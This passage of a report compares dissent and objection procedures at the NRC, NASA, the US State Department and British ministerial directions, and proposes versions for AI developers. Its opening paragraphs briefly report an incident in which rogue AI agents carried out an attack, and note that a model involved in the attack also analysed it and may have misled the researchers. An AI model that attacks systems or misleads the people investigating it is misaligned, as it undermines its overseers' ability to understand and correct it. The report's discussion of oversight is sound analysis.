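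Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning. One of the two models involved in the attack also did the analysis, so the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them. In a post quoted by Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood described the model's output as often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Even so, the researchers said they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

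An AI agent that takes messages at face value may mark an objection as resolved because a manager wrote "we talked this through and everyone is comfortable", even if the objector never replied. A person should read a random sample of the threads that the agent has cleared. If a sample of 59 contains no missed objections, the earlier formula suggests that fewer than 5 percent of the cleared threads contain one. But if the agent cleared 10,000 threads, that could still leave nearly 500 with missed objections, so a clean sample can't show that the agent has missed nothing important.

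Nine of OpenAI's researchers spoke to the outside team in some depth, even though the company was still working on the incident. But OpenAI set the dates and excluded the quality of its own investigation from the scope. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, said the outside investigation covered only a small part of what had happened, and arguably not the most important part.

METR acknowledged that a full investigation of an incident like the Hugging Face one, including its causes, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. An auditor of dissent records can't know in advance how long the work will take either, because that depends on how much is missing. The contract should let the auditor stay until they can trace a random sample back to the record, and set a fixed number of days only as a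 minimum.

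## Dissent procedures in nuclear regulation, spaceflight and government, and how they have worked

An auditor can check a dissent record only if the organisation has a procedure for creating one. Some government bodies have had such procedures for half a century, including some that do the kind of safety-critical work David Robinson found his OpenAI colleagues had never done. There is good evidence that these procedures get objections written down, but much less evidence that they change decisions.

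*Stifling Dissent*, a comparison of US agencies by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, distinguishes two designs for dissent procedures. A reporting mechanism makes sure leaders know about an objection. A resolution mechanism investigates the disputed issue and reaches a conclusion, and agencies with mostly technical disputes tend to prefer it. The State Department's channel is closer to the first design, and the procedures at NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) are closer to the second. Britain's ministerial directions fit neither, because they require a politician who overrules an official to accept responsibility in writing.

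### Objecting to a draft at the NRC

The NRC licenses and inspects American nuclear reactors. Its staff can object to a draft through one procedure and to a settled position through another. The rules described here date from 2020 and 2023, before a March 2026 revision intended to make both procedures faster.

Before the NRC issues a document, the people responsible for its contents sign to show that they agree, a step called concurrence. Under NRC (2020), anyone who wrote, contributed to, reviewed or has to sign the draft can refuse to concur. They normally have to raise the problem informally first. If that fails, they fill in a form giving their reasons, the effect on the agency's mission and an alternative. Their supervisor can add comments. A coordinator then summarises the issues, and the objector corrects the summary, which makes it harder for the agency to answer a weaker objection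 than the one it received.

The manager above the person who will sign the document approves the answer to the objection. Everyone on the signing list receives the completed form, and those who had already agreed can withdraw their agreement. Colleagues therefore see the objection while they can still act on it. Anthropic's procedure for internal feedback on risk reports does not guarantee this.

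The document normally can't go out until the manager has signed the answer. In rare cases it can go out earlier, but the signer has to coordinate with the director of the Office of Enforcement, which runs the procedure. There is no fixed time limit, and the schedule is based on the document's due date. Managers should postpone that date if they need more time, and they must not hold the objector responsible for the delay.

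An auditor who read only the final documents would miss some of this dissent. If the objector later agrees, the official document does not show that anyone refused to sign it, although the form stays in the files. Employees can also ask to come off the signing list without filing a form. The official copy then omits their name, and their supervisor is supposed to tell the other signers why. The agency has to write an evaluation only if the objector asks for one.

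NRC staff rarely use the non-concurrence process. An NRC chart of non-concurrences from 2007 to 2019 has a scale that ends at 25 a year, and the agency makes thousands of regulatory decisions in that time. The NRC was also slow to settle the rules. It issued them in November 2006 as an interim directive that it expected to last about a year. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's later *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* still recommended guidance on deadlines, responsibilities, and keeping objectors informed about the progress of their cases.

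### Challenging a settled position at the NRC

A Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) challenges a position the NRC has already adopted. Almost any employee or contractor can file one. For example, an inspector who had no part in a colleague's inspection report can't refuse to sign it but can file a DPO against it, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #194* explains.

Under the directive in NRC (2023), each accepted differing professional opinion (DPO) goes to a panel, normally of three experts, including one from the objector's list of suggestions if they provided a list. The chair can't be the objector's supervisor or that supervisor's boss. The panel should ignore the objector's qualifications and possible motives. It agrees on a written summary of the issues with the objector and then investigates. It sends a report to the head of the responsible office, or a deputy,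 who makes the decision. The report is not binding, but the objector receives a copy and can see whether the decision departs from it. The file must let an outside reader follow the reasoning, as the audit standard AS 1215 also requires.

A differing professional opinion (DPO) at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could take more than ten months to resolve if the objector appeals, even if the agency meets every deadline it aims for. The NRC's goals are 10 business days to screen the DPO, 10 to try an informal settlement, 10 to set up the panel, 75 for the panel's report and 30 for the decision. These add up to 135 business days, or a little over six months. The objector then has 15 business days to appeal to the NRC's top staff official or, for some offices, to the commissioners, who aim to answer within 77. The challenged position stays in force in the meantime unless managers decide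 to act sooner.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps files on differing professional opinions (DPOs) for 30 years. An objector can ask for public release, but management decides what to publish. Outsiders can also request a file under the Freedom of Information Act. NRC's *FOIA/PA-2010-0149* (2010) includes a nine-page DPO from October 2008, which the agency released 18 months later. An employee who wants confidentiality can file through a manager willing to act as a go-between, although a records request may still reveal the employee's identity. The procedure does not cover fully anonymous objections.

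Michael Peck, formerly the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed a differing professional opinion (DPO) in 2013, arguing that the reactors should shut down until the operator had shown that important equipment could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The NRC rejected his view in 2014, then again on appeal, and the plant kept running. He still got an independent panel, reasons for the decision and an appeal, which is far more than a tester at an AI company can count on today.

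### What the NRC learned from its own reviews

Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, reviewed both dissent procedures for the NRC and collected more than 400 concerns from surveys, interviews and earlier studies. The agency's tracking data confirmed the complaints about slowness but contained nothing that could confirm or refute the other concerns. The NRC therefore couldn't use these data to judge the quality of the reviews.

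Senior managers and others Harrison interviewed largely agreed that the NRC would keep the programs even if they never changed a decision. They valued giving staff a formal hearing and a reply. That is a respectable reason, but a company that judged its dissent procedure by the same standard could truthfully call it a success while overruling everyone who used it.

Harrison pointed out that a valid objection improves a decision only if the employee files it and the reviewers reach the right conclusion. If, for example, staff file 60 percent of their valid objections and reviewers handle 70 percent of those correctly, the procedure catches 42 percent (0.6 × 0.7) of the problems that staff have noticed. Better reviewing alone could raise this to 60 percent at most. Any further improvement depends on staff being more willing to file, and Harrison warned that a bad experience can discourage both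 the objector and their colleagues from filing.

Fear of reprisal was serious enough that the NRC studied it in 2018 and considered the findings when it revised its directives. Managers are not allowed to count a differing professional opinion (DPO) against anyone in an appraisal. On request, the inspector general tries to tell the DPO program's managers how many people have alleged reprisal and how many of those allegations were substantiated. These figures are useful, but they omit people who suspect they were denied a promotion for objecting and do not complain.

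The NRC announced its revised Differing Views Program on March 6, 2026. The program aims to spend significantly less time on each case without weakening safety, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). In the ADVANCE Act, Congress had similarly asked that an objection's effect on decisions and schedules match its importance for safety. Mike King of the NRC told Nuclear News that the agency had been "pretty slow" and that many of the issues were not very significant for safety. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) had also called for more proportionate handling.

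A procedure that takes six months and three experts is too much for a minor complaint, but the two sides often disagree about how much an issue matters for safety, as they did in Peck's case. If the manager under challenge can rate an objection as minor, a faster procedure would make it easy to dismiss. Under the 2023 rules, the objector also rates the issue on the form, and experts from around the agency can advise on the rating. A developer that wants a fast track should keep both safeguards.

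### Challenger and Columbia

NASA's dissent procedure is for engineers who have to persuade managers before a launch. On January 27, 1986, the night before the space shuttle Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, recommended against launching below 53°F. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints. NASA managers challenged the recommendation on a conference call. Thiokol's managers then talked among themselves, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

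The presidential commission on the Challenger accident found that the senior NASA officials who made the final decision had never heard about the original recommendation against launching. Engineers at the contractor Thiokol had put it in writing and argued for it, but it did not get past middle management. After Thiokol's Allan McDonald told the commission about the dispute, the company took away much of his job and restored him only after pressure from Congress.

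In January 2003, a piece of foam hit the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers tried three times to get pictures of the possible damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote a strongly worded email about this but never sent it. Columbia broke up on its return, killing all seven people aboard. The accident board, as quoted by NASA's inspector general, blamed barriers within NASA that had "stifled professional differences of opinion". It also found that managers had expected engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, even though the pictures the engineers wanted were the best way to find out.

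A dissent form would have helped most in the Challenger case, if it had carried the engineers' recommendation against launching to the people who made the final decision. In the Columbia case, a form might have given Rocha an accepted way to bypass his managers, but he could equally have left it unsent.

### NASA's Formal Dissent

After the Columbia disaster, NASA gave its engineering, safety and medical specialists a line of authority separate from that of the managers responsible for cost and schedule. These specialists, called technical authorities, also guide Formal Dissent, which was called "Dissenting Opinion" until August 2020. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) defines a Formal Dissent as a substantive disagreement with a decision that someone considers contrary to NASA's interests and important enough for a timely review by higher management.

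According to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, a team member can agree with a decision, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and raise a formal dissent. The second option keeps small disagreements from reaching senior managers. It also leaves no formal record, so an auditor can't tell a team that agreed from one in which half the members had doubts but went along.

In a formal dissent at NASA, the two sides write a joint statement with the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations, and present it together to the next level of management. This stops a manager from summarising an engineer's case without the engineer present, which is close to what happened before Challenger. The objector receives the decision in writing and can appeal as far as the NASA Administrator. NASA prefers to settle the dissent before acting, but a project manager can go ahead at risk if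 the next level of management knows about it.

NASA has published little about the results of its dissent procedure. According to Harrison's review, NASA measured the procedure only through questions in safety culture surveys. Those can show whether staff feel free to speak, but not how many dissents they filed or how many launches changed as a result. In its training message *Dissenting Opinions*, NASA acknowledges that before some accidents, decision-makers never heard technically sound objections. It tells managers to seek out dissent rather than wait for someone to file a form.

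### Starliner and the letter of 2025

Boeing's Starliner spacecraft launched on June 5, 2024, with two astronauts, for a test flight planned to last eight to 14 days. Thruster and other propulsion problems kept it in orbit for 93 days, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026). NASA sent it home empty, although Boeing maintained that it was safe, and the astronauts came back months later on a SpaceX craft. Starliner landed without trouble, but NASA had not known enough about the thrusters to be confident that it would, so the landing doesn't show that the doubters were wrong.

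NASA released a 311-page investigation of Starliner's crewed flight test on February 19, 2026, SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reports. NASA put the flight in its most serious class of mishap, along with Challenger and Columbia. NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman said that "the most troubling failure revealed by this investigation is not hardware" but decision-making and leadership, according to Scientific American. The investigators also described communication breakdowns and unprofessional conduct, according to Republic World's *Technical Difficulties Apparent* (2026).

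By then NASA had had a formal route for dissent for well over a decade, so having one does not guarantee healthy decision-making. Judging whether the procedure itself failed would require knowing how many people on the Starliner program filed a dissent, what they asked for, and whether others disagreed but did not file one.

In July 2025, more than 280 current and former NASA employees wrote to the agency's interim head to oppose what they called "rapid and wasteful changes", and described the letter as their formal dissent, according to Flying (2025). The White House had driven those changes, so no NASA manager could have resolved the dispute by reviewing the agreed facts. That month, the Environmental Protection Agency put about 140 employees on leave after they signed a similar public letter. A procedure for technical objections gives little protection to people who protest publicly and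 call it dissent.

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

In 1970, President Nixon wanted to fire a group of American diplomats who had signed a letter against the invasion of Cambodia. They kept their jobs, and in February 1971 the State Department gave officers the right to submit a dissenting statement "without fear of pressure or penalty", according to The Foreign Service Journal (2023). The department's first instructions, issued that November, did not require anyone to act on a dissent. After an internal staff forum objected, the department created the Dissent Channel in April 1972 and made its Policy Planning Staff responsible for handling messages, according to *The State Department Dissent Channel* by AFSA, the diplomats' union and professional association.

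US citizen employees can use the State Department's Dissent Channel to disagree with substantive policy, but not to complain about personnel matters. Policy Planning shares the message with senior officials, acknowledges it within two days and normally replies within 30 to 60. The policy is not paused while the reply is pending, and the employee cannot appeal. The message is not attached to the document it criticises, as a dissent in a national intelligence estimate is, so someone who reads the policy may not know that anyone objected.

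According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State’s “Dissent Channel”* (2017), the department seems to receive only a few dissent messages a year. The exact number is hard to establish because the messages are sensitive and often classified, which also makes it hard to know whether they have any effect. The Foreign Service Journal article claims that recent messages led to new policies and changes to existing ones. Holly Holzer, who co-wrote it, used to oversee the channel, so she was in a good position to know but also had a reason to think well of it. Readers can't check the claim because the messages are still classified.

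Even when a dissent message leaks, it is rarely clear whether it changed policy. On July 13, 2021, 23 staff at the US embassy in Kabul used the State Department's Dissent Channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left, and urged the department to speed up evacuations. The next day, the White House announced evacuation flights for Afghans who had worked with the United States. It had been planning those flights for weeks, so the message probably did not cause them. Kabul fell on August 15, sooner than the staff had feared.

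When the House Foreign Affairs Committee demanded the Kabul message in 2023, the State Department resisted for months, arguing that disclosure would discourage future dissent. It gave in after the committee threatened to hold Secretary of State Antony Blinken in contempt. An AI company would probably make the same argument to an auditor, and the argument has some merit. But Congress was investigating whether the department had ignored a warning, and without the message it would have had to rely on the department's own account.

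The State Department's rules forbid punishing people who use its Dissent Channel, but their careers can still suffer through decisions that nobody has to explain. A 2016 American Foreign Service Association (AFSA) column in The Foreign Service Journal warned that dissent would decline if mid-level officers had to compete for scarce jobs and saw political appointees take the senior ones. AFSA's annual awards for constructive dissent help a little by showing that some colleagues admire it.

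### British ministerial directions

In Britain, the most senior official in each government department, usually called the permanent secretary, is also its accounting officer and answers to Parliament for its spending. The official has a duty to object if a minister's spending proposal fails any of four tests. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, lists these as regularity (whether the spending has legal authority), propriety, value for money and feasibility. If the minister insists, the official asks for a written order, called a ministerial direction. The official then carries it out, and the minister takes responsibility.

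The official can't spend the money until the minister signs. The official also sends the papers to the head of the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament. The auditor therefore receives the objection without having to look for it, which is the feature AI companies most obviously lack.

The government has normally published ministerial directions since 2011, according to its *Ministerial Directions* collection. If a direction has to stay confidential, the official shows it to the chairs of two parliamentary committees, explains why it is confidential, and says when publication should become possible, according to a Treasury answer to Parliament on Parallel Parliament.

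Ministerial directions are rare. Hansard (2000), the record of Parliament, lists 25 for the 1990s. According to the Institute for Government (2021), ministers issued fewer than three a year on average in the decade before 2020, then 19 in 2020. Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds* (2021) reports that most of the 19 concerned emergency support for businesses during the pandemic. Officials could not show that the schemes were good value, and ministers decided to fund them anyway. The rise was due more to the unusual circumstances of that year than to a collapse in relations between officials and ministers.

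Even this short list has had gaps. In Hansard (2002), a Treasury minister apologised because the department's count had left out a direction from the previous year. If a finance ministry can miss one of a few formal orders, an AI company shouldn't assume its log is complete.

In June 2015, Richard Heaton, the permanent secretary at the Cabinet Office, objected that a £3 million grant to the charity Kids Company would be poor value for money. Two ministers directed him to pay it. The charity closed in August, days after it received the money. The objection did not stop the payment, but anyone could see who had warned against it and who had overruled the warning. Peter Riddell, then head of the Institute for Government, told Civil Service World that a direction protects officials when they appear before a parliamentary committee, and that it usually follows a long and vigorous argument.

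### The designs compared

| Procedure | Who may file | Who answers | Does the decision wait? | Can the objector see the answer and appeal? | Does the file become public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC non-concurrence | Staff who wrote, reviewed or must sign the draft | The manager above the signer | Normally | Written answer on request. No appeal, but can file a DPO later | If the objector asks and management agrees |
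| NRC DPO | Almost any employee or contractor | An office head or deputy, after a panel reports | No | Yes, but contractors can't appeal | If the objector asks and management agrees |
| NASA Formal Dissent | Any team member | Higher management, up to the Administrator | Preferably, but managers can proceed at risk | Yes | Not routinely |
| State Department Dissent Channel | US citizen employees | Policy Planning Staff | No | Receives a reply but can't appeal | No |
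| British ministerial direction | The department's accounting officer | The minister | Until the minister signs | Sees the order but can't appeal | Normally |

The procedures that hold up a decision are open to fewer people. Only someone with a role in the draft can use non-concurrence, and only one official in each department normally asks for a direction. Almost everyone at the NRC can file a DPO, but filing one does not suspend the decision. If any employee could stop any decision, a few persistent objectors could paralyse an agency, so an AI developer would probably also have to limit who can hold up a decision.

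### Recording dissent and changing decisions

All of these procedures create records. The NRC has decades of numbered cases, and according to an undated Treasury answer on Parallel Parliament, the British government had published 41 directions. POGO found few public cases in which American dissent channels changed a decision. Secrecy partly explains this, since an agency that quietly corrects a mistake has no reason to publicize it.

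The record also leaves out successful objections, because a ministerial direction is issued only when the minister refuses to back down. If officials objected to 100 spending plans and ministers dropped or changed 90 of them, only the other ten would appear on the published list of directions. Someone who read only that list would conclude that objections never work. The Institute for Government says that ministers who receive a warning normally choose another option, but nobody publishes a list of the plans they abandoned.

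The NRC's records can also omit dissent, because staff should try to settle disagreements informally first and nobody has to keep a written record of those talks. Harrison's interviewees thought the number of objections resolved this way could not be measured. They also warned against judging the procedures by the number of cases. Filings can rise because staff trust the system more or because decisions are getting worse.

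A developer could collect better evidence from the start. The coordinator could note the planned decision before anyone answers an objection, then record whether the decision, the test or the published text changed, and ask the decision-maker why. Objections settled in conversation should also be recorded, in a line or two. These records wouldn't prove that an objection caused a change, as the Kabul message shows, but the company would have more evidence than its tracking dates provide.

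### What an AI developer could copy

A company with launch dates could adopt non-concurrence almost unchanged. Each evaluator responsible for part of a system card would either sign it or file an objection, and nobody could approve the release until a manager above the approver had signed an answer to any objection. The company could set a limit of, say, five working days for the answer. To release the model sooner, it would need the agreement of someone outside the product team.

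The DPO's timetable is far too slow for a single release, because the model might be out of date before the panel reported. The procedure would suit an objection to something that affects many models, such as the two-hour limit in the tests that evaluator G criticised. G could refuse to sign the system card in March and ask a panel to decide by the summer whether future tests need a longer limit. A developer with few experts in the subject could invite an outside evaluator onto the panel, much as the NRC's panels can consult national laboratories.

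A joint statement of facts like NASA's would take very little effort and would help in most disputes. NASA's option to proceed at risk needs more care. A company could sometimes release a model while a dispute continues if the model runs on the company's own servers, because it can still withdraw the model. It should settle objections before publishing a model's weights for anyone to download, because it can't recall them afterward.

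The British direction would work best one level up, between the chief safety officer and the chief executive. If the safety officer said the evidence didn't support a release and the chief executive wanted to go ahead, the safety officer would have to ask for a signed order stating the objection and the reason for overruling it. Trade secrets are not much of an obstacle, because the company could copy the rule for confidential directions. It would send the full order to the chair of the board's safety committee and to an outside auditor, with a date for reconsidering publication, and tell the public only that an order exists. Executives may dislike signing such an order, and the procedure is partly meant to make them reluctant.

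Harrison's comparison included one company, the drugmaker Pfizer, which had an ombudsman and prioritized confidentiality but focused on compliance. Like Anthropic's noncompliance channel, that system may have had no place for purely professional disagreements. According to the same comparison, the US Food and Drug Administration's survey results improved after it made differing opinions much more visible to staff. A developer should therefore probably publish closed cases internally, even if it keeps them from the public.

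These procedures get much of their force from public law, which a company can't reproduce by writing a policy. NRC employees can take a reprisal complaint to an inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that protects government whistleblowers. Journalists can request the files. British officials have reason to insist on a ministerial direction because Parliament can question them about the spending, and ministers have to defend their choice in public. A chief executive who signs an order to release a model faces no comparable scrutiny unless a regulator, a court or the company's own board asks to see the order.
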